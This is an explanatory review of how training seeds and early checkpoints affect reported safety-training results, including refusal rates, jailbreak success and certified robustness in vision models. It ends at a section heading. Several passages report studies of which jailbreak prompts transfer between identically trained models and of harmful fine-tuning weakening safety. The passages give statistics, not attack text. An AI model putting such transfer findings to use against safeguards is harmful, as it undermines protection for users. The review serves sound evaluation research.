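# Training seeds and early checkpoints in reporting safety-training results for language and vision models

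## What is a training seed, and when does it matter to a safety claim?

A neural network starts training with random weights and works through its training examples in random order. The training program uses a random number generator to make these choices, and the generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the training seed. Training with a different seed but the same data, code and settings produces different final weights. A run is one execution of a training procedure, from its starting weights to its final weights.

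Seeds matter to AI safety because researchers judge safety training by its results on a few trained models, often just one. Safety training is any training meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, behave as intended, or withstand adversarial inputs or harmful fine-tuning (further training on harmful data). The usual test compares a model trained with a new method to one trained without it, so the difference between them reflects both the method's effect and chance variation between the training runs.

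*Safety for Whom?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse requests for harmful political persuasion, and ran the same training with seeds 42 and 123. It also tested the models on general harmful requests and counted the answers that LlamaGuard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked as unsafe. For one training recipe, the reported mean and spread imply 19.8% unsafe answers in one run and 21.3% in the other, compared with 26.3% before training. The same recipe therefore cut unsafe answers by 6.5 or 4.9 percentage points, depending on an arbitrary choice of seed.

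### Where the difference comes from

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) lists the main ways the seed affects an ordinary neural network. The seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. The order matters because the network updates its weights after each small batch. The seed also fixes dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any one part. Image models usually add random crops and flips of the training pictures.

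Reinforcement learning adds another source of variation, probably a large one, because the model produces much of its own training data. The model writes answers (called rollouts), a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. An unusual answer early on can therefore change what the model later writes and learns from. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026) studies whether models disclose their failures after reinforcement learning. In its experiments, the seed fixes both the order of the prompts and the random numbers used to generate the rollouts.

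Hardware can also make training runs differ. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel and rounds as it goes, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. The order can change between runs, and no seed controls it. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured a difference of 0.003% in the output of a single operation. They could turn the effect off in the software library they tested, but this reduced speed by about 15%. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, removed every other source of randomness and still got models that made different predictions. When they ran the same training on ordinary CPUs, the weights were identical after 10,000 steps.

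A change as small as a rounding error can make training produce a different model. Summers and Dinneen showed this with a small image classifier (general machine-learning evidence, not safety evidence). They trained it twice, the second time changing a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, one model classified 31% of the test images correctly and the other 41%. Both finished near 90%, but with different weights and different mistakes. Summers and Dinneen also varied one source of randomness at a time, with 100 runs for each. Initial weights, example order, image augmentation and hardware arithmetic each gave nearly the same spread in final accuracy, and varying all of them together gave hardly more. On this account, training amplifies any difference, so fixing one source while leaving another free does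 little to reduce the spread.

In later work, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that sharing initial weights did reduce disagreement in most of their settings. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reproduced the one-bit result but found that it depends on the length of training.

### One model from pretraining to evaluation

A language model passes through several stages before anyone measures its safety, and each stage uses a different seed. For *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 models in a way that keeps these stages separate.

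In pretraining, the model, which has 1 billion parameters, learns to predict text by training on 100 billion tokens (word fragments). The pretraining seed fixes the model's initial weights and the order of the text. The result is a base model. In post-training, the base model learns first from example answers, including refusals, and then from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better (direct preference optimisation, or DPO). Post-training starts from the base model's weights rather than random ones, and in this experiment the post-training seed fixes only the order of the examples.

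In the last stage, evaluation, the finished model writes 20 answers to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get past a refusal. A language model picks each next word partly by chance, and the sampling seed fixes those picks without changing the model's weights. Researchers can remove most of this randomness by setting the temperature, which controls how random the picks are, to zero. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* to isolate the effect of the training seed. They then repeated the test at a temperature of 0.7, where chance in training and chance in answering both contribute to the variation in results.

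Chang and colleagues also tested whether a seed determines the outcome of a pretraining run. They repeated one run twice with the same seed and bit-identical initial weights, gave the resulting models the same safety training, and compared which jailbreaks worked on each. The correlation was 0.844 between models from these repeats, 0.814 between models from different pretraining seeds, and 0.985 between models that shared a base model. Reusing the seed produced, for most purposes, a new run, so experimenters should count runs rather than seeds. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) make the same point about reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*.

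"Mean over five seeds" in a results table can therefore refer to different things. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) used five generation seeds, repeating the attack and the answers without retraining anything. In *SHARD* (2026), retraining every model was too expensive, so the researchers kept the trained weights fixed and sampled five answers per prompt. They warned that this does not replace retraining with several seeds.

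### A safe model and a method that makes models safer

"This released model is safe" is a claim about one set of weights. The uncertainty is in what people might ask the model, so the claim needs to be tested on many varied prompts, with several answers to each if the model's answers vary randomly. How the model would have turned out under another seed doesn't matter to this claim, since nobody will use that model.

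"This method makes models safer" is a claim about every run the method could produce. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) call a single model an artifact and the process that created it a procedure. They studied BERT, a Google language model whose performance thousands of papers had discussed, mostly based on a few released copies. They pretrained it 25 more times so that others could check whether a finding held for the procedure. They write L(S) for the expected score of a run with seed S, and a claim about the procedure concerns the average of L(S) over all seeds. Testing one run, however precisely, gives only one value of L(S).

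That is why 1,000 prompts put to one model do not count as 1,000 runs. A drug trial that measures one patient's blood pressure 1,000 times has the same defect. Suppose a method yields models that fulfil 20% of harmful requests on average, and single runs typically lie 3 points from that average. For one run tested on n prompts, the squared error of the estimate is roughly

σ² + p(1 − p)/n

where σ is the 3-point spread between runs and p is the 20% rate. With 1,000 prompts the typical error is 3.3 points. With 100,000 prompts it is still 3.0, because more prompts shrink only the second term. Ten runs with 100 fresh prompts each give the same 1,000 answers and bring the error down to 1.6 points. (They also cost ten trainings, which is the whole difficulty.)

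A statistically significant result from a single training run can be misleading. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times by reinforcement learning to maximise accuracy, and measured a behavioural effect of +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110 in the three runs. Each effect was statistically significant on its own, so anyone who had trained only once would have reported a clear effect whose direction depended on the seed.

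Repeating training does not make up for a very small test set. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) trained one defence against harmful fine-tuning twice in an identical configuration. After the attack, one model refused 20% of harmful requests and the other 40%. But the test had only ten prompts, so the gap is two answers, and the models sampled their answers at random. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the gap came from training. *SafeEvo* (2026) reports the uncertainty from training separately from the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. It gives results over four training seeds per condition, and also a bootstrap over its 159 prompts, which redraws the prompt set many times (with repeats) and recalculates the difference between methods each time.

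### Mean, standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Lyu and Rahmani (2026) report the result of every run in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*. They gave one model the same DPO safety training with seeds 1 to 5, then tested each resulting model on 655 toxic prompts. The five models refused 84.73%, 84.89%, 85.19%, 85.04% and 85.04% of the prompts.

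- The mean is the sum divided by five, 84.98%.
- The standard deviation is how far single runs typically lie from their mean. Take each run's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares, divide by the number of runs minus one, and take the square root. The answer is 0.17 points. Further runs make this figure more reliable, but they do not make it shrink.
- The standard error is how far the mean of the runs typically lies from the true mean, the one that unlimited runs would give. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of independent runs: 0.17/√5, or 0.08 points. Four times as many runs would halve it.
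- The 95% confidence interval is a range around the mean. If researchers repeated the whole experiment with fresh runs and calculated a range each time, about 95% of the ranges would contain the true mean. For five runs the range extends 2.78 standard errors each way, here from 84.76% to 85.19%.

The multiplier of 2.78 comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only a few runs. Using it assumes that results roughly follow a bell curve around their mean. With two runs the multiplier is 12.7, which gives an interval of about 11% to 30% unsafe answers for the two Qwen3-8B runs above. That interval includes the model's rate before training, 26.3%, even though both runs had lower rates.

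Lyu and Rahmani's narrow interval covers only the variation from repeating post-training with different seeds on one base model, with fixed data and fixed prompts. The five models refused between 555 and 558 of the 655 prompts, so the seed hardly mattered in this set-up. A different sample of 655 prompts could easily move the refusal rate by 2 or 3 percentage points (the usual formula for a proportion gives a margin of about 2.7), more than ten times the margin for seeds. Whether a seed matters to a claim depends on how large the claimed gain is compared with the spread between runs, which varies a great deal between training procedures.

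### The safety measures

The evidence in the following sections uses a handful of measures.

- The harmfulness rate is the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils; lower is safer. Fraser and colleagues calculate it on 440 requests from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, with a second language model as judge. When the requests are jailbreaks, papers often call it the attack success rate.
- The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. On harmful requests higher is safer. On harmless ones it measures over-refusal, a cost of safety training.
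- Robust accuracy applies to image classifiers. It is the share of images still classified correctly under a given attack, usually a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice.
- Certified robustness is the share of images for which a proof shows that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. It does not depend on which attack the tester thought of.

A safety gain is the difference in one of these measures between models trained with a method and models trained without it. Repeating the training would not correct a flaw in how the measure is scored. For example, Akram and colleagues scored harm by counting keywords, and found that a polite refusal containing the words "harmful" and "illegal" can score worse than dangerous instructions that avoid them.

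### Early checkpoints and short runs

Full training takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for substitutes that take less, such as early checkpoints and short runs. An early checkpoint is the set of weights saved part-way through a full-length run. Sellam and colleagues released 28 checkpoints for each of five runs, saved at intervals over two million training steps. A short run is a separate run planned to end early. Jordan trained the same kind of image classifier for 4, 16 and 64 passes through the data, with 60,000 separate runs at each length.

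An early checkpoint from a long run and the final model from a short run can be trained on the same amount of data and still differ, because of the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Most schedules lower it towards zero by the planned end of the run, and the network settles as the steps get smaller. Summers and Dinneen trained their classifier for 500 passes, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.40 and then fell along a cosine curve. At pass 250 the rate was still about 0.20, whereas a run planned for 250 passes would have lowered it to almost nothing by then. Multiple checkpoints from one run also don't count as separate runs. All 28 from one of Sellam and colleagues' runs share the same initial weights and training history.

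## How much do language models' safety results vary between identical runs?

Repeating the same training with a new seed usually changes a language model's average refusal or harmfulness rate by a few percentage points, though the amount depends on the set-up. The refusal rates of Lyu and Rahmani's five safety-trained models, described above, were within half a point of one another, while the widest gap between five fine-tuned models in this section is 9 points. The prompts a model fails on can change a good deal even when its average barely changes.

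### Harmless fine-tuning with five seeds

Fraser and colleagues studied how much fine-tuning on harmless data reduces a model's safety. They used two open models, Llama-3.2-1B (1 billion parameters) and Mistral-7B (7 billion), and two public collections of instructions with answers, Dolly and Alpaca. Each collection contained 14,624 examples and no safety-related questions. They fine-tuned each model on each collection with five seeds, for five epochs (passes through the data), and measured the harmfulness rate after every epoch.

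Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness rate substantially in all four combinations of model and data, so the loss of safety isn't due to an unlucky seed. The size of the loss is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs, the five models' harmfulness rates ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

Variation of this size can hide or reverse a small effect. On average over the five seeds, the Llama models were more harmful at temperature 0.7 than at temperature 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with a single model might have found the opposite. A larger effect was clear despite the variation. Fine-tuning did far less damage, again over five seeds, when Fraser and colleagues replaced the human-written answers in the training data with answers Llama had written.

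The range of 0.73 to 0.82 appears in their discussion of answers written at temperature 0.7, so it includes chance in answering as well as chance in training. The paper doesn't divide it between the two, but simple arithmetic gives a ceiling for the first. Suppose each of the 440 answers were an independent draw with a 78% chance of fulfilling the request. One model's score would then have a standard deviation of √(0.78 × 0.22/440), or 2.0 points. Five models with the same true rate would differ by about 4.6 points on average between the lowest and the highest. The real figure is lower, because a model answers many requests the same way every time. Chance in answering is therefore unlikely to explain the whole 9 points, and training probably explains most of it. (This was also the widest of 20 combinations of model, data and epoch at that temperature, so the typical gap is smaller.)

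Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on GPT-4o-mini, a closed OpenAI model that customers can fine-tune through a web interface. They fine-tuned it on Alpaca with five seeds. On average, the fine-tuned models were safer than the original, whereas the open models had become less safe. They suspect that OpenAI applies safety measures during or after fine-tuning. The five models still varied widely in safety at both temperatures. They compared seeds only on Alpaca, where each run cost $17.42. Each run on Dolly cost $37.95.

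### How much answers vary without retraining

A finished model can refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens in four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, with five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 answers.

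That headline figure combines the effects of sampling seed and temperature. The table separates them by giving the percentage of requests whose label changed across five sampling seeds at one temperature, and the percentage whose label changed across all 20 answers.

| Model | Temp. 0 | Temp. 0.3 | Temp. 0.7 | Temp. 1.0 | All 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 9.9 | 11.3 | 12.6 | 18.4 |
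| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 23.6 | 27.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 15.4 | 20.1 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 17.6 | 18.6 | 18.4 | 27.7 |

At temperature 0, a model's five answers to a request should in principle match, but Llama 3.1 8B wrote identical text all five times for only 73.4% of the requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for 17.6%. Larsen attributes the differences mainly to rounding on the graphics processor. Temperature 0 therefore reduces the variation in answers but doesn't remove it. The judge also varied, giving different labels to identical answers for 9 of the 154 requests where all five of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were identical. Fraser and colleagues assume that any variation at temperature 0 comes from the training seed. These results cast some doubt on that assumption, although their study used different models and a different judge.

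Some labels changed because the cases were unclear. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable, and requests about self-harm the most stable. Many labels also switched only between partial help and refusal. Averaged over the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label under the three-way scheme, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial help as refusal.

A model's refusal rate can be stable even if its answers change on a quarter of requests, because one unusual answer out of 20 is enough to count as a change, and changes in opposite directions cancel. For Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 1.0, an average of 7.4% of the answers to a request had a different label from the most common one for that request. This implies a typical error of about 1 percentage point in a refusal rate measured with one answer to each of 876 requests.

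The noise matters more when judging a model's response to a single request. One answer from Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the majority of five answers for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, and for 90.3% at temperature 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends sampling one answer per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones.

### How much each training stage adds

Chang and colleagues built their 150 models from DataDecide, a public collection of pretraining runs. DataDecide includes 25 data recipes, each combining a source of text with rules for filtering and mixing it. For each recipe, they took three base models that differed only in the pretraining seed and post-trained each one twice, changing only the seed.

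They then calculated each model's non-refusal rate, the share of its answers to jailbreak prompts that a judge model did not label as refusals, and divided the variance in this rate (the square of the standard deviation) among the data recipe, the pretraining seed and the post-training seed. The recipe accounted for 49% of the variance (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining seed within a recipe for 32% (16% to 59%), and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%).

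About half of the variance between models came from chance in training. The standard deviation was 3.5 percentage points for the recipe, 2.7 for the pretraining run and 2.1 for the post-training seed. The pretraining and post-training figures combine to about 3.4 points, which is how far a single model typically lies from the average for its recipe. Random variation in the answers contributed only 0.15 points, because every model answered each of more than 3,000 prompts 20 times.

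These shares depend heavily on the judge and the prompts. The table gives each share of the variance, with the standard deviation in percentage points in brackets.

| Source of variation | Jailbreaks, main judge | Jailbreaks, second judge | Harmless prompts, main judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data recipe | 49% (3.5) | 23% (1.7) | 12% (1.6) |
| Pretraining run | 32% (2.7) | 49% (2.4) | 72% (4.1) |
| Post-training seed | 19% (2.1) | 28% (1.8) | 16% (1.9) |

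The main judge, WildGuard, misses many refusals. Two of the researchers labelled a sample of answers by hand and confirmed only 53% of those WildGuard had counted as non-refusals. Correcting for this lowers the average non-refusal rate from 52.8% to 27.8%. The percentages in the table's first column include the correction, but the standard deviations do not. The data recipe is the largest source of variation under WildGuard but the smallest under the second judge. The intervals are also too wide to show whether the pretraining run or the post-training seed matters more for jailbreaks. Under both judges, training seeds together account for roughly half of the variation or more.

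Seeds still mattered much less than a large change to the safety training. Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in the first stage of post-training with the same number of examples from other public sources. For the main recipe, the average non-refusal rate fell from 49% to 25%, a drop about seven times the typical distance between a single model and its recipe's average. A researcher could detect an improvement of that size with very few runs, but an improvement of 3 points is no larger than the ordinary difference between seeds.

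Even the last stage of training alone can change results by several points. Chang and colleagues took one version of OLMo 2 1B, another open model with 1 billion parameters, that had already been trained on example answers. They ran the DPO stage on it with three seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. The three models refused 71.6%, 67.4% and 70.1% of the requests in SORRY-Bench. On OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, they refused 37.3%, 29.7% and 30.9%. When the researchers repeated one run with the same seed, no benchmark score changed by more than 1.6 points.

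Lyu and Rahmani also varied only the DPO seed, yet their runs' refusal rates stayed within half a point of each other. The spread measured in one DPO set-up is therefore a poor predictor of the spread in another.

### Over-refusal varies more than harmful compliance

In several of these comparisons, the seed affected refusals of harmless requests more than it affected responses to harmful ones. Among the 150 models, the two training seeds together produced a standard deviation of about 4.5 points on harmless prompts and 3.4 on jailbreaks. In the DPO check, the largest gap was the 7.6 points on OR-Bench-Hard-1K.

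*Safety for Whom?* reports similar results in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. Its experiment compared two seeds for each of three training recipes, at matching epochs from 1 to 12. The largest differences between seeds were 2.3 points in the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests, 4.1 points in the refusal of political requests, and 8.0 points in over-refusal on XSTest, a set of prompts that tests whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

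Two seeds give only a rough idea of the spread, and these are the largest differences over many epochs and recipes, so a typical difference would be smaller. The main effects that *Safety for Whom?* reports, from adding training examples near the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable requests, were much larger than the differences between seeds. But when a method appears to lower over-refusal by a few points in one run, the improvement may be due to the seed. This is a particular risk for claims that a model became safer without refusing more harmless requests, because over-refusal is the less stable of the two measures.

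### Equal averages can hide different failures

Two models that each fulfil 20 out of 100 harmful requests have the same harmfulness rate, whether they fulfil the same 20 requests or two completely different sets of 20.

The same problem occurs outside safety. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) trained RoBERTa-large, an earlier language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, average accuracy was 85.05% with a standard deviation of 0.24 points, but each pair of models gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average.

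To compare failures on jailbreaks, Chang and colleagues calculated each model's non-refusal rate on every prompt from its 20 answers, then correlated these rates between pairs of models. A correlation of 1 means the two models' rates rise and fall together from prompt to prompt, and 0 means they have no such relationship. Two models can correlate perfectly even if one has a higher average rate.

Twenty answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, so even two copies of the same model would correlate below 1. The researchers corrected for this in two steps:

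- They split each model's answers into two halves and compared the halves to estimate how closely the model's results would agree with a repeat of the same test. For the main data recipe this was about 0.94.
- They divided the correlation between two models by the square root of the product of the two models' self-agreement. For two models on the same base model, the raw correlation of 0.930 became 0.985.

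Over all 25 recipes, the corrected correlations were as follows.

| What differs between the two models | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 0.982 to 0.985 |
| Pretraining seed, same data recipe | 0.811 | 0.804 to 0.817 |
| Pretraining seed and data recipe | 0.779 | 0.766 to 0.788 |

In every recipe, a new pretraining run on the same data changed which prompts got past the model, and changing the data as well made little further difference. The drop in agreement from changing the run was 5.4 times the further drop from changing the data.

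Averages can hide this variation. The twelve models trained with the main recipe (three base models with four post-training seeds each) had similar average non-refusal rates, between 46% and 52%. But models from different pretraining runs correlated at only 0.814, compared with 0.985 for models from the same run.

Chang and colleagues found that a prompt that got past one model at least nine times in ten was equally reliable against a model with the same base and a new post-training seed 75.0% of the time. Against a model from another pretraining run on the same data, it was equally reliable 60.9% of the time. Rankings of jailbreaks were less stable. The most successful of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most successful on the other in 67% of pairs that differed only in post-training seed, but in only 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs. A developer who pretrains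 a model again can't rely on tests of the old version to assess the new one.

Still, much of what a tester learns from one pretraining run carries over to another. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from another run, where they worked 93% as often. A correlation of 0.811 is also high by most standards.

The judge's errors don't seem to explain the pattern. Two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, without knowing which model had written each one. In these labels, the correlation was still 0.156 higher between models with a shared base than between models from different pretraining runs. The interval around that difference is wide (0.036 to 0.294), so the check is stronger evidence for the direction of the difference than for its size.

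The result also applies only when the safety data stay fixed. In a comparison using three base models and one alternative set of safety data, the choice of safety examples affected which prompts got through more than the pretraining run did. Models with the same base model but different safety data correlated at only 0.558, well below models with different pretraining runs and the same safety data.

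### Running the same seed again

Reusing a seed has different effects in pretraining and post-training. When Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run from identical initial weights, the resulting models agreed with each other only slightly more than models from different seeds did. In a short test, runs with the same seed had different weights after one step. By the end of full pretraining, the repeated run's weights were 94% as far from the original run's weights as those of a run with a different seed were.

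They also trained one base model that shared only its initial weights with an earlier run, and another that shared only the order of the training text. Neither made the models' failures detectably more alike. The correlation was 0.822 in both cases, and 0.823 for models that shared neither. With just one new run of each type, they could have missed a small effect. Bhojanapalli and colleagues did usually see a benefit from shared initial weights.

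Post-training was far more repeatable. Chang and colleagues repeated post-training for twelve models with the same base models and seeds, changing only how the graphics processors divided the work in the first stage. The weights differed slightly, but each model and its repeat behaved almost identically on the test. Their corrected correlation averaged 0.9999, and no average non-refusal rate on jailbreaks changed by more than 1 point.

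This is probably because post-training starts from a finished base model and changes it relatively little, so small rounding differences have less chance to grow. Repeating post-training with the same seed would have badly understated the spread in this experiment, so researchers need to change the seed to measure it.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Chang and colleagues trained models of at most 1 billion parameters because their comparison requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. They note that another group pretrained ten 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initialisation seed. Each run took about 15,000 A100 GPU-hours.

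The study's results don't show clearly whether the effect of a new pretraining run shrinks as models grow. The measure is the difference in correlation between models that share a base and models that don't. For the main recipe, it was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Three sizes from one family are too few to project to models hundreds of times larger.

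The Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B experiments extend the evidence on fine-tuning seeds to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Each experiment uses a single base model, so it doesn't measure variation from pretraining. Larsen tested models with up to 12 billion parameters but did not retrain any of them.

None of these experiments measures how much results vary between runs when safety training uses reinforcement learning. Chang and colleagues stopped before the two reinforcement-learning stages of the post-training recipe they followed, and those stages add no safety data. The variation could be large. In the three *Why2Speak* runs described above, which trained a model for accuracy rather than safety, the measured effect changed sign depending on the seed. Researchers who use reinforcement learning for safety should therefore measure the variation in their own set-up instead of relying on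 a figure measured with DPO.

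## How much do vision models' robustness results vary between identical runs?

How much image classifiers' robustness varies between identical runs depends mostly on whether they were trained for it. If they were, single runs typically fall within about a point of their mean. Classifiers trained only for accuracy can differ greatly in how much perturbation they withstand, even when they are almost equally accurate.

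### Ten classifiers with nearly the same accuracy

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained a small residual network (a common type of image classifier) ten times on each of two datasets, changing only the seed. One dataset was MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. The other contains images of the surface of Mars, which the network sorts by whether they show frost. They trained the networks only to label the images correctly, and stopped each run once the model reached 99.4% accuracy on the test images for MNIST or 84% for Mars.

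They then ran a verifier on the first 100 test images from each dataset. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to a given amount, the perturbation size, cannot change the model's answer. An image counted as certified only if the verifier found a proof within five minutes.

| Dataset | Perturbation size | Mean certified robustness (%) | Standard deviation (points) |
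|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0005 | 67.5 | 4.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1 | 5.9 |
| Mars frost | 0.0007 | 55.8 | 6.3 |
| Mars frost | 0.0008 | 48.4 | 6.0 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1 | 11.8 |

The standard deviation across the MNIST models was 0.057 points for accuracy and 28.9 points for certified robustness at a perturbation of 0.007. The gap in certified robustness between the best and worst models reached 83 points. On the Mars images, the standard deviation was 0.198 points for accuracy and up to 11.8 points for certified robustness.

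The stopping rule exaggerates this contrast. Every run stopped at almost the same accuracy, so accuracy could not vary much. The runs may also have differed in length, which could explain some of the spread in robustness.

The small number of images also adds to the variation, at least for Mars. If ten models were equally robust overall but each passed or failed individual images independently, their scores on 100 images could still have a standard deviation of up to 5 points. That is close to the 4.9 to 6.3 points in five of the six Mars rows, but far too small to explain the 11.8 points in the remaining row or any of the MNIST figures.

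### Why the spread peaks at one perturbation size

A small difference in the perturbations two models tolerate can produce a large difference in their robustness scores when the test uses a perturbation size near their limits. Suppose two equally accurate models withstand perturbations of up to about 0.0065 and 0.0075 on a typical image. Both would pass on nearly every image at 0.002 and fail on nearly every image at 0.02, but at 0.007 the first would fail on most images and the second would pass on most.

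The spread between models is therefore roughly the spread in their tolerance multiplied by how steeply certified robustness falls as the perturbation grows. On MNIST, the mean fell by 27 points between 0.006 and 0.007 and by 32 points between 0.007 and 0.008, or about 30 points per 0.001. Dividing the 28.9-point spread between models by this slope gives a spread in tolerance of about 0.001. This is an upper estimate, because a curve averaged over different models is flatter than the curve of any one of them. The Mars results fit this account. The mean fell fastest, by 9.3 points, in the last step, from 0.0008 to 0.0009, where the standard deviation jumped to 11.8. Le and Cao report no larger perturbations for Mars, so the true peak in standard deviation could be higher.

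*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) measured tolerance more directly, by calculating how far an image had to move before the model misclassified it. It used MNIST models trained with five seeds each, under both ordinary and robust training. The distance varied less between seeds for the same image than between images for the same seed. This is compatible with Le and Cao's result. If many images have a tolerance close to the tested perturbation size, even a modest shift in tolerance moves many of them above or below that size at once.

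A standard deviation in certified robustness therefore means little without the perturbation size. The same ten MNIST models would look very consistent if the perturbation were small enough for all of them to pass or large enough for all of them to fail.

### Is the spread larger than published gains?

Le and Cao compared their figures with the largest gain in each of 11 papers on improving certified robustness. These gains ranged from 2.04 to 9.85 points. According to Le and Cao, none of the papers reported a confidence interval. They concluded that the results are probably unconvincing, because a gain smaller than the standard deviation between seeds could easily be luck.

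The comparison is weaker for Mars than for MNIST. Le and Cao used the highest of the six Mars standard deviations. A chi-square test of whether the true standard deviation exceeds a given value gave a p-value of 0.046 for the second-largest gain (8.5 points) and 0.17 for the largest. At the other five perturbation sizes, the standard deviation was smaller than five of the 11 gains. The test also assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is doubtful for a score that cannot go below 0 or above 100.

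The bigger problem is that Le and Cao trained their models in the ordinary way, whereas much of this literature is about models trained so that a verifier can certify them, which is called certified training. Most current versions rely on interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces each pixel with the range of values it could take under attack and carries these ranges through the network.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) give a small example in *CTBENCH*. A toy network adds two inputs, sets the sum to zero if it is negative, and subtracts the result from 2. If each input lies between −1 and 1, the sum lies between −2 and 2, the result of the second step lies between 0 and 2, and so does the final output. An attacker who keeps each input between −1 and 1 therefore cannot make the output negative. Certified training uses such bounds to calculate a worst-case loss and adjusts the weights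 to reduce it.

Training of this kind produces models that tolerate far larger perturbations. On MNIST, researchers usually test these models at perturbations of 0.1 and 0.3. Mao and colleagues' models reached certified accuracies of about 94% at 0.3, counting only images that the model also labeled correctly. Le and Cao's models had lost nearly half of their images at 0.007, a perturbation more than 40 times smaller.

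The spread between runs is also much smaller. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) searched for the best settings of four certified training methods, then trained each selected configuration with three seeds. The largest standard deviation they observed was 0.5 points. Three runs give a poor estimate of any one standard deviation, but even the largest of these many estimates was small.

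Two of the four methods, CROWN-IBP and SABR, are among Le and Cao's 11, with gains of 9.85 and 7.26 points. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. Gains of 7 to 10 points would then be at least ten times the typical difference between seeds. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) had earlier repeated IBP training with ten seeds on two datasets and two types of network, and found that allowing a margin of two standard deviations would not have changed its conclusions.

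Le and Cao's figures therefore don't undermine the large gains from these two methods, though the figures may still apply to other methods. Several of the remaining nine papers use different approaches, such as adding random noise to the input and averaging the answers. The experiments on IBP-based training don't show how much those papers' results vary.

The difference likely arises because ordinary training does not directly optimise a model's tolerance to perturbations, so two runs can satisfy the training objective equally well and end up with different tolerances. Certified training penalises a model whenever its tolerance falls short of the target, so tolerance can vary much less between runs.

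### Small gains and the effect of tuning

A spread of half a point between identical runs is still enough to make close comparisons unreliable. Mao and colleagues retrained six certified training methods with the same code and carefully tuned settings. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, five of the six had certified accuracies between 35.11% and 35.41% at the larger of two perturbation sizes. Ranking these five from one run each would be little better than guessing.

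Tuning affected the results far more than seeds did. The original certified accuracy of CROWN-IBP at the smaller perturbation size on CIFAR-10 was 53.97%. Mao and colleagues raised it to 57.11%, and Kaulen and colleagues to as much as 60.94%, mostly through better settings and implementation. The total gain of about seven points is 14 times the largest standard deviation between seeds. Newer methods also lost much of their apparent advantage once researchers tuned the older ones as carefully. At a perturbation of 0.3 on MNIST, the best published result's lead over plain IBP fell from 0.52 points to 0.15 after tuning. Running an under-tuned baseline with more seeds would have made the misleading comparison look more reliable.

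Tuning can also select a configuration because of a lucky seed. Kaulen and colleagues trained each candidate configuration only once during their search, because repeating every run would have taken too much computation. When they retrained the selected configurations with three seeds, some were worse than others on both ordinary and certified accuracy, even though the search had chosen them as the best trade-offs between the two. Lucky runs probably explain why they were selected. Kaulen and colleagues therefore ignored differences of less than 0.5 points between their results and earlier ones.

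### Adversarially trained models

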